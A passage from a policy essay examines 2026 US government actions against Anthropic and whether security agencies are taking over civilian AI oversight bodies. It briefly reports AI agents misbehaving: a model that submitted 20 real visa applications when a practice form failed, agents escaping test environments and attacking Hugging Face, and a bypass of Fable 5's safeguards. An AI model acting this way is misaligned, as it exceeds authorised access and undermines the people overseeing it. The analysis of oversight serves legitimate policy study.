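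The legal paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote a four-page justification on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal finding on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Seventeen former national security officials later told an appeals court that the Pentagon had decided before finding its reasons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

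Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic. Section 3252 of the defence procurement code, a 2010 provision, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Lin found nothing in Section 3252 that let Hegseth order contractors to drop Anthropic altogether. Ball noted that the formal designation was much narrower than the threat, because it stopped contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work but not elsewhere.

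The government's technical case did not hold up in the lawsuit. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the model might contain backdoors. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its contractors test before use. The government backed away from the backdoor claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's model. It then argued that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press.

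The Pentagon's more serious worry was having to call Anthropic in real time to ask for an exception to its limits, an arrangement Michael testified the company had suggested. Few commanders would want to depend on that. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses.

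But the Pentagon accepted similar limits from OpenAI, a competitor. OpenAI says that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An OpenAI employee wrote in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that the company would build its own safeguards into the system and station its engineers with the military. The full contracts are not public, so OpenAI may have conceded something that Anthropic would not. Still, the limits alone seem unlikely to explain why the Pentagon punished Anthropic and hired OpenAI.

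Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. The two courts reached conflicting results. Judge Lin blocked the president's order and both of Hegseth's actions on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and exceeded its powers under Section 3252.

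The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, and that "manipulate" did not require a bad motive, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because contract talks failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

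The Pentagon could apply Katsas's reading of the 2018 act to developers other than Anthropic, including OpenAI, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

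Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026: *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026: *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 act remains in force.

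The government hurt Anthropic without getting what it asked for. The company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the full ban stood, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the dispute. But investors still valued it at more than $900 billion, and it went to court instead of accepting Hegseth's terms.

### The letter of 12 June

The Commerce Department acted faster and much less publicly. Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

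Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for a smaller group of users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both for everyone that evening instead of trying to sort customers by nationality. American customers therefore lost access to a product that the letter had not forbidden them to use, though Anthropic's older models stayed available.

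The letter gave no specifics about the government's concern. Officials told Anthropic that they knew of a way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5's users from accessing Mythos's hacking abilities. The company replied that the method worked only in one narrow case and that people could use it to get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

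Some observers had little sympathy for Anthropic. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, pointed out that the company had spent months telling people how dangerous its model was, and said a government would eventually take such a company at its word. Ball could not tell whether officials were punishing Anthropic or being extremely hawkish about national security.

The government never published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the department most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for an export that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent many such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. It had never used one so broadly, and this was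 the first known export control on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic would have found this order harder to fight in court than the designation. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export law from the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law companies use to challenge federal agencies and one of the laws Anthropic won under in California. A company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution, but it first has to find out why the government issued it, and its customers can't use the product in the meantime.

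The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days. Anthropic announced this in a notice, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied to his blog, and said it would begin restoring access the next day. It did not explain in the notice why the department had lifted them.

### Stopping a product and running a laboratory

| | Steel mills, 1952 | Supply-chain designation, 2026 | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
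|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seizure hours before a strike | Ban three days after the threat; formal finding four days later | Both models off the same evening |
| Legal basis | None that the Supreme Court accepted | Section 3252 and the 2018 supply-chain act | Unpublished; probably the 2018 export law |
| Stated reason | Steel for the Korean War | Danger of sabotage, later a lack of trust | A way around Fable 5's safeguards |
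| Technical knowledge | Supplied by the mills' own managers | Four-page memo; backdoor claim mostly abandoned | No details in the letter |
| Means of challenge | Lawsuit, decided in 55 days | Two lawsuits with opposite results | Very limited court review |
| Duration | 55 days | Broad ban: 27 days. Designation under the 2018 act: in force since March | 18 days |

In 2026, officials could easily stop a product with a letter or a social media post, because the companies and agencies that received it complied. Officials also needed very little technical knowledge. The judges who upheld the designation seem to have treated ignorance about the model as a reason to uphold it. At a hearing in May, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

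The letter fits the definition of a takeover, although a narrow and short one. For eighteen days, export-control officials made a developer withhold its best models from foreigners, without a model registry, a compute-reporting rule or a statute written for AI. This kind of control was already so easy to impose that a civilian oversight system could hardly have made it easier.

This weakens the takeover objection mainly for products made by large American companies that sell to the public or the government. A supply-chain designation would have little effect on a developer with no federal customers. Export controls generally do not cover software that anyone can download, so a letter like the one Anthropic received would not remove an open-weight model from the internet. A law that let a regulator block any model would cover both cases, but an agency that later controlled the regulator would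 have more power than officials had in 2026.

An AI law could also make government control last longer. Lin blocked the broad ban within a month because Hegseth had gone beyond the statute, and the Commerce Department withdrew its letter in less than three weeks. Under Jackson's framework, a president acting under a clear licensing law would have the strongest authority, and developers would have fewer grounds to sue.

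Neither case shows that the government could run a laboratory. Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic work for the Pentagon but never did so. The Pentagon already had copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off, and the company had no technical way to enforce the usage limits in its contract. But Anthropic had trained the model to refuse some requests. To remove those refusals reliably, the Pentagon would have needed a new version, which Anthropic's engineers would have been best placed to train.

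Those engineers might have refused. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their own companies stood to gain from its exclusion. In 1941 the government could pressure the Inglewood strikers by telling draft boards to cancel their exemptions from military service. There is no draft now, and a good AI researcher can easily find another job. A steel mill could also keep running under new orders because its managers and workers already knew what to make. A research laboratory has to keep deciding what to try next, and an official who does not understand the work can't easily tell whether the researchers are doing their best.

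The export letter did affect work inside the laboratory in one way, by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the models they had helped build. Kahn reports AI critic Gary Marcus's warning that such orders could persuade Chinese-born researchers to return to China. A government could badly damage a developer this way without gaining any ability to direct its work.

Governments can run advanced laboratories. The American government owned Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, and a general ran the wider project. But the scientists mostly wanted to be there, and the University of California managed the laboratory under contract. A government with the support of an AI developer's leaders and staff might take over the developer quickly, even with no oversight system. If the leaders and staff resisted, the government would need other people who knew how the developer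 worked. Outside evaluators who had spent months there could supply some of that knowledge, though probably not enough to replace its researchers.

Both 2026 actions also created new ways to monitor companies and their customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), contractors may now have to search their systems for Anthropic products, report what they find and stop using them if told to. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which of their users were foreign nationals and which of their programs called the banned models. If developers start checking nationality, the next export letter will be easier to obey, and officials could keep it in force longer because American customers would not lose access.

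Officials are already using supply-chain powers against other companies. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, December 2026) describes federal restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek as the latest sign that these powers are becoming more important to the government. DeepSeek is closer than Anthropic to the foreign suppliers Congress had in mind, so restricting it is a much more ordinary use of the law.

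## Have security agencies taken over civilian AI bodies, or built their own?

In 2026 the Pentagon and the Commerce Department's export-control officials put heavy pressure on Anthropic without using a civilian AI regulator. The takeover objection is a narrower prediction that security agencies will turn civilian oversight bodies to their own purposes where such bodies exist. They now operate in the United States, Britain and the European Union, so we can examine what has happened to each.

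A security agency has taken over a civilian body if it directs the body's staff or uses the body's data or powers for its own ends. It has bypassed the body if it has built a separate route to AI developers and left the body with less to do. It has left the body alone if the staff still answer to their own ministry, choose their own work and decide who sees their findings. A body can fit more than one description.

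### Executive Order 14409

When President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, the federal government could already examine unreleased models through the Commerce Department's testing centre. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) in charge of the new arrangements instead of the centre. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, whose National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the centre.

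The order's text in the Federal Register sets out a process with four steps:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work, and set a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the decision after consulting CISA's director, the president's science adviser and other officials.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition.
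3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose which trusted partners get early access.

The 30-day period comes before the first release to outside partners, such as companies that operate critical infrastructure, and the public release may come much later. The government could therefore see a model well before most of the developer's customers know about it.

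All four steps are voluntary for developers. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from citing the order as a basis for licensing, but it doesn't limit departments' powers under other laws, which a later section preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to make Anthropic withhold two models from foreigners.

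Austin and Barsky (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, wrote that the order moved the NSA and the Treasury into "central oversight roles". Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026) overstates the order's novelty by describing it as the federal government's first involvement in the development of models before their release. The Commerce Department's centre had already been testing unreleased models under its own agreements. The new element was that an intelligence agency decided which models warranted oversight.

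There are good reasons to involve the NSA. It knows more about hacking than a standards institute does, and published tests might help attackers or let developers train their models to pass them. The civilian arrangement was not very open either. The Congressional Research Service points out that NIST's early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not require the government to publish its evaluations and did not cover other developers.

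The order mostly bypasses the civilian centre, CAISI. That weakens the takeover objection, because the NSA got its new role from a presidential order and did not have to take over a regulator first. Critics can reply that the NSA still depends on civilian work. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent, reports that the NSA and CAISI both carry out the testing. If so, the centre's staff are using their skills and contacts in a process that a security agency leads. But a company news page is a weak source for this, and the order does not assign testing to the centre.

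The NSA is also a possible customer for the models it assesses, and those two roles could conflict. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national-security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The NSA may therefore want to use the abilities it is testing. If it wanted a model for its own operations, it might also prefer that few other people had it. The fourth step would let it recommend this to the developer, which could ignore the advice.

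Security agencies have less control over other parts of the order. The order told the Treasury to work with the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could coordinate how they find software flaws and release patches. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported the launch in mid-July. The clearinghouse helps companies repair their systems, but the order gives it no authority over AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run it, so its capacity is uncertain.

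### The Super Intelligence Force

Security officials gained a larger role in October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on 4 October that Clayton would lead a new Super Intelligence Force to shape the administration's AI policy. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton can already ask other federal departments for information relevant to national security. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and companies.

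Two of the four leaders, Clayton (the chair) and the Pentagon's Emil Michael (a vice chair), come from security agencies. The other two come from civilian agencies. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Scott Kupor runs the federal personnel office. The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, so it has more direct legal power over most AI products than the intelligence director does.

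CISA has no seat on the task force, even though the June order made it one of three lead agencies. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators, the companies CISA was set up to help. CISA's absence is a clear sign that a civilian agency is losing influence, although it still takes part in other federal AI work.

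### A reporting system designed at the Pentagon

The task force's first subject was an incident that occurred while Anthropic was testing a model. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

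The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). OpenAI and other developers had disclosed several cases of AI agents escaping their test environments, often weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

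On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models. According to a White House account that Stan cites, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

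They did put Michael in charge of designing a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) and other problems. Michael also wrote the Pentagon's justification for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic, which is still fighting that designation, would report its failures through his system. Even a developer on good terms with the Pentagon might worry that a frank report could later count against it in a contract dispute.

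The day after the meeting, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, including notifying the government. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. Anthropic's visa applications would probably meet this definition.

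California, New York and Illinois would probably not require a report of the same event, because they define incidents much more narrowly. A federal system based on the October definition would therefore receive reports of many incidents that the states' civilian regulators would not. If it worked, the security agencies would have a fuller record of AI failures than the regulators whose files critics fear the agencies might seize.

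The state regulators have kept their own reporting systems so far, and there is no public sign that a security agency has taken their reports. But California and Illinois can accept reporting under a strict enough federal system in place of their own. A civilian channel would then lose its reports with the state's consent.

Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a parallel task force at the Justice Department, announced on 5 November, that includes the FBI and the National Security Division. It is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. Most of its stated work is ordinary law enforcement, but it gives security officials early notice of cases against AI developers.

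### Leniency for companies that report

At a task force meeting on 12 November, Michael described his progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

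The task force issued a statement the next day, quoted in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks* (Uren, 2026). The task force argued that AI has changed the risks, so "prior standards for taking regulatory action in response to cyber incidents may be outdated", and that strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect on reporting and information sharing". It therefore urged regulators to be more lenient for at least twelve months.

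Accounts differ on who would benefit. Uren describes help for organisations that fall victim to AI-powered attacks. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, quotes a passage about organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which also points to victims. But Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report based on one unnamed official, presents the advice as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents. The published wording would clearly cover a hospital hacked by a rogue agent, but it is much less clear that it would cover the company that built the agent.

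The advice is also not binding. A federal regulator can reject it, state regulators can still impose penalties under their own laws, and customers can still sue the companies. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information gives companies firmer protection, but it was written for threats to computer systems and may not cover every way a model can misbehave.

The advice partly supports the takeover objection. A group led by the intelligence director was trying to influence how civilian regulators enforce their own rules, which is a reason to worry about the regulators' independence. But critics expect security agencies to borrow regulators' powers, and this group asked regulators to use those powers less, in exchange for information. That would make the regulators less useful to anyone who wants to coerce a company.

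### The December deadlines

On 3 December, members of the task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce a process for checking that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
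- By 31 January 2027, the companies will have minimum standards for these internal controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance with the accord.

These commitments affect how companies supervise their models, but the companies still decide what to build and when to release it. They also choose and pay the auditors, and the White House's account doesn't mention any right for the task force to see the results. The accord has no legal force, though a company that broke it might expect trouble from officials who also control contracts and export licences.

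The task force is therefore a new body led by security officials, and it does not meet the definition of a takeover. Its members can ask for reports and issue warnings, but they have no new power to direct developers. The task force is better evidence that security agencies can build their own oversight than that they need to take over someone else's. Its February recommendations could change that, especially if it asks Congress to make reporting compulsory or to give Michael's system powers of its own.

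### The civilian testing centre

Of the civilian AI bodies, CAISI comes closest to having been taken over. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two anonymous former officials who said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The article does not identify the office, and the objection depends heavily on whether it is a national-security office.

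If the office deals mainly with national security, the arrangement would look like the start of a security takeover. If it deals with science policy, the centre would have come under closer political control, but no security agency would have taken it over. The centre's work already had a strong security element, since the NSA and the Defense Department belong to its national-security taskforce. The Associated Press did not report anyone using the centre's access to tell a developer what to release.

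The centre is poorly placed to refuse. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. An acting director with another full-time job is less likely to risk a fight like the one in the early 1900s, when the census director refused his own secretary's order with the cabinet's support. The centre also has no statute protecting its test results from the rest of the government, so officials may be able to get them with an informal request.

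The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Supporters of the new arrangement argue that working closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. They may be right, because a small office inside a standards institute has little influence over the NSA or the Pentagon. But an office that depends on the White House to grow may find it harder to publish results that embarrass the president or a company he favours.

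The centre has also stopped publishing research, according to the Associated Press. In August, members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. It did help write the October practices, but general advice does not let outsiders check how a particular model behaved or whether the government responded sensibly. Without the test reports, they have to rely on developers' own accounts and on officials who can keep their reasons secret.

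Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and Michael show that the administration is treating model safety as a national-security matter, an approach that favours secrecy and executive discretion over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His complaint applies whether security agencies commandeered CAISSI or went around it, because either way fewer decisions about AI would be open to public scrutiny.

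CAISI's experience is the critics' best current example, but the centre lacks the reporting duties and legal powers they most often warn about. Its weakness could be why officials found it easy to draw into the White House, which would suggest giving civilian bodies secure leadership and legal independence. That weakness could equally be why the administration gave the NSA the leading role in June.

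### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute had ties to security agencies before it took its present name. It grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI, whose advisory board in 2023 included the director of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park.

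In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, fraud and the development of chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and domestic security, set up a joint team on criminal misuse. Ministers also said the institute would work with the Defence Ministry's research laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

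The institute had studied cyberattacks and biological weapons from the start, so its new name described much of its existing work. It also remained in the science ministry, and a civilian minister made the change openly. These facts weaken the possible criticism that a civilian safety body was turning into a security one. The closer ties would make it easier for security agencies to learn what the institute's testers find, but they do not give those agencies new power over developers, because the institute has no such power itself.

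British security agencies also have little need to take over the institute. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, the government can already compel communications companies to help, and it has used that power on Apple. An agency that wanted to know what a new model could do might value the institute's tests and its relationships with laboratories. But developers give the institute access voluntarily, and they could withdraw it if they thought the institute was being used for espionage or coercion. The agencies therefore have a reason to leave it in civilian hands.

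The British case gives the objection modest support, since it shows that a government can shift a civilian body's priorities towards security with a single announcement, particularly if no statute defines the body's work. It provides no example of security agencies using the body to decide what a company builds or releases.

### The EU AI Office

The European AI Office has more to offer an agency that took it over, including detailed incident reports and the backing of the Commission's power to restrict or recall a model. If strong civilian powers attracted security agencies, the office should be an obvious target, but there is no public evidence that any agency has tried to take it over.

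The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024 within its digital policy department. The European Union has no equivalent of the NSA or the Pentagon that could take over the office. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the union's small intelligence centre relies largely on what national services choose to share. In late 2025 the Commission said it was considering a small intelligence cell of its own, but even that would be far from a full spy service.

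National governments could still try to influence the office. One member state might want to protect a leading developer based there, and another might want the office's information about foreign companies. Either would have to work through an institution that answers to 27 governments and whose decisions companies can challenge in the EU's courts. A single country's intelligence service would therefore find it hard to use the Commission's recall power without other governments noticing.

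The European case is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that strong oversight powers quickly lead to a takeover. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026, so it has had only a few months to be tempted or pressured. Europe's institutional structure may be more useful evidence, because a regulator is harder to take over if no single government controls both it and a security agency.

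### Why these cases cannot settle the question

The table gives a provisional verdict on the civilian bodies as of early December 2026, along with evidence that would change it.

| Civilian body | Verdict so far | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Bypassed in June; possibly under White House direction since | Proof that a security office directs its tests or uses its access to control releases |
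| CISA | Bypassed by the task force, but a lead agency under the June order | A seat on the task force, or the loss of its other AI work |
| US state regulators | Left alone | A federal demand for their files, or a federal channel that replaces theirs |
| UK AI Security Institute | Left in its ministry, with closer security ties | A move to a security department, or security agencies choosing which models it tests |
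| EU AI Office | Left alone | A national intelligence service obtaining its files or steering its decisions |

Counting how many bodies have been taken over would be a misleading way to judge the risk. If each of five bodies had an independent one-in-four chance of being taken over in some period, all five would escape about 24 percent of the time (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). The risk could therefore be serious even if no body had been taken over, and CAISI's uncertain position means that one may have been.

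The cases are not independent either. The same president and many of the same officials are behind all the changes to the American federal bodies, so those cases may be better evidence about one administration than about civilian oversight in general. Another president could close the task force or turn it into a regulator. The British and European bodies watched events in Washington and may have changed their plans in response.

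Some of the most important evidence is secret, including the NSA's benchmarks, the models it has examined and any informal arrangements it has with CAISI. Outsiders are much more likely to learn about a public reorganisation than about an intelligence officer reading a regulator's files. Describing a civilian body as "left alone" can therefore only mean that nobody has reported interference.

The objection also mainly concerns a crisis, when officials are frightened enough to override normal limits. The events of 2026 alarmed the administration, but not enough for it to seize a laboratory or order a halt to all frontier training. A worse incident might lead security agencies to use civilian systems they have so far ignored.

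Finally, most of the relevant American system had gone before security agencies took a larger role in AI. President Biden's compute-reporting scheme had already ended, so they had no federal flow of reports to take over. They may have built something new because they do not need civilian systems, or only because there was little worth taking. A better test would be a country with a powerful civilian AI regulator, strong security agencies under the same government, and a serious AI emergency. The European Union has the regulator and the United States has the security agencies, but no government yet has all three.

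## Does civilian oversight make a takeover more or less harmful?

Critics of civilian oversight have to show both that security agencies would commandeer a strong civilian regulator in a crisis and that this would do more harm than the control a government would improvise without one. Defenders reply that oversight gives worried officials a milder option, keeps people from outside the security agencies involved, and makes any intervention better informed and easier to challenge.

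### Something milder for officials to do

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, make the most developed case for preparing early. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation now but spend almost any amount of money on the ability to regulate later. They want reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing, better hiring, and security standards for laboratories. They estimate that the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

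Winter and Bullock are in a hurry because institutions take years to build. They discuss a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the American government will suddenly take over AI development, perhaps in 2027 or 2028. They are less certain than he is, but they think a government is more likely to do this if it has no other good options. They add that if he is right, a prepared government will run the project better. They thereby concede that the same preparation would help a government carry out a takeover, and critics of oversight could use this against them.

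The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic tests the claim that milder options restrain officials. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the Commerce Department already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release. The department used export controls anyway. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". The department's testing centre can examine a model but has no authority to restrict one, so officials had no option between asking Anthropic and cutting off its foreign users.

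An oversight system that only collects information may do little to reassure frightened officials. A civilian regulator would probably need some power to delay or restrict releases to give them a real alternative to a takeover. But a security agency that later took over the regulator would want that power most.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* explains that Anthropic wants the government to have such a power, provided that officials use it through a fair process based on technical facts. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* commented that Anthropic "kinda asked for this", which is a little unfair, since the company had asked for a legal process and received a letter on a Friday evening. But a statute would not guarantee the process Anthropic wants. The supply-chain laws that the Pentagon used against the company also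 had procedures, and an appeals court upheld the designation under one of them.

Early access to a model can also tempt officials to delay its release. In *Locked Down*, an essay from August 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht discusses the executive order that lets the NSA see advanced models up to thirty days before other partners do. He expects officials who see a model first to realise that they could stop it. They might not openly forbid a release, but they could test slowly and take longer to return the developer's calls. An intelligence agency like the NSA may want a model for its own operations. A civilian tester has less reason to hold a model back, but it would face the same pressure to do so after an alarming result.

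### Keeping outsiders involved

Leicht calls his position "optimistic fatalism". He thinks the risks from AI are real and governments are strong, so security agencies will gain control over AI whatever anyone says. He therefore wants to spread some of that control among civilian agencies, Congress and organisations outside government.

Leicht worries most about secrecy. Once information about AI models is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they have the knowledge and secure facilities to handle the next problem. They then take on more work, which gives them more knowledge that nobody else has. Independent testers could interrupt this cycle. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated what had gone wrong. Leicht thinks many people would have felt much worse about an investigation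 by an underequipped intelligence agency. He hopes outside testers will become so good that the NSA can't claim to be the only competent judge.

Leicht was less fatalistic in 2025, when he argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that security control of AI was not inevitable and that people who treated it as inevitable were helping to bring it about. The events of 2026 gave him good reason to change his mind. But his earlier warning also applies to his later essay, because officials may find a takeover easier to justify if even its opponents say it is coming.

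One of his examples is also weaker now, because civilian staff can stay involved and still lose their independence. In August he cited the recovery of the Commerce Department's testing centre as evidence that a competent civilian body eventually gets invited back. Since then, the president has created a task force under the intelligence director, and former officials have said that the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office.

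Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that regulators with new powers will find reasons to use them, and Bullock (2026) concedes in a shorter version of the argument that he can't promise officials will never abuse those powers. Their main safeguard is supervision of agencies by Congress and the White House, but White House supervision offers no protection if the president wants the takeover. A reader commenting on Bullock's article wrote that the Supreme Court had ruled on 29 June that members of the Federal Trade Commission serve at the president's pleasure. If so, the president could remove an agency's leaders for refusing to cooperate, even if Congress designed the agency to be independent.

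Congress is a more promising check at the moment. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and are promising to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. But some incoming committee leaders are reportedly lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

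Leicht wants Congress to pass a basic AI law quickly, even if waiting would produce a better one. He argues that laws passed during a crisis often give more power to the executive, as the Patriot Act did after the September 2001 attacks. He favours the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers.

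The bill would also replace differing state rules with uniform national standards. If developers then reported to a federal department, the Director of National Intelligence could ask for the reports unless the law's confidentiality clause prevented it. A law that gives Congress a larger role could therefore also make it easier for security agencies to get developers' reports.

### Better information and a right to object

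Winter and Bullock argue that a well-informed government can respond to an emergency with less drastic measures. The June order seems to support their argument. Officials were alarmed by a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter backing Anthropic's claim that other public models offered similar help. A test comparing Fable 5 with its competitors might have shown officials whether it was unusually dangerous.

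The government could already test Anthropic's models, so lack of access was not the problem. Officials have not explained whether they consulted the testing centre or what it told them. Information can restrain officials if the law requires them to obtain it and explain their decision. The June order came with neither requirement.

Better information could also make control more effective. A better-informed official might have written the June order so that American customers kept their access, and would be harder for reluctant researchers to fool. Evaluators' knowledge would therefore prevent some accidental damage but make deliberate damage easier.

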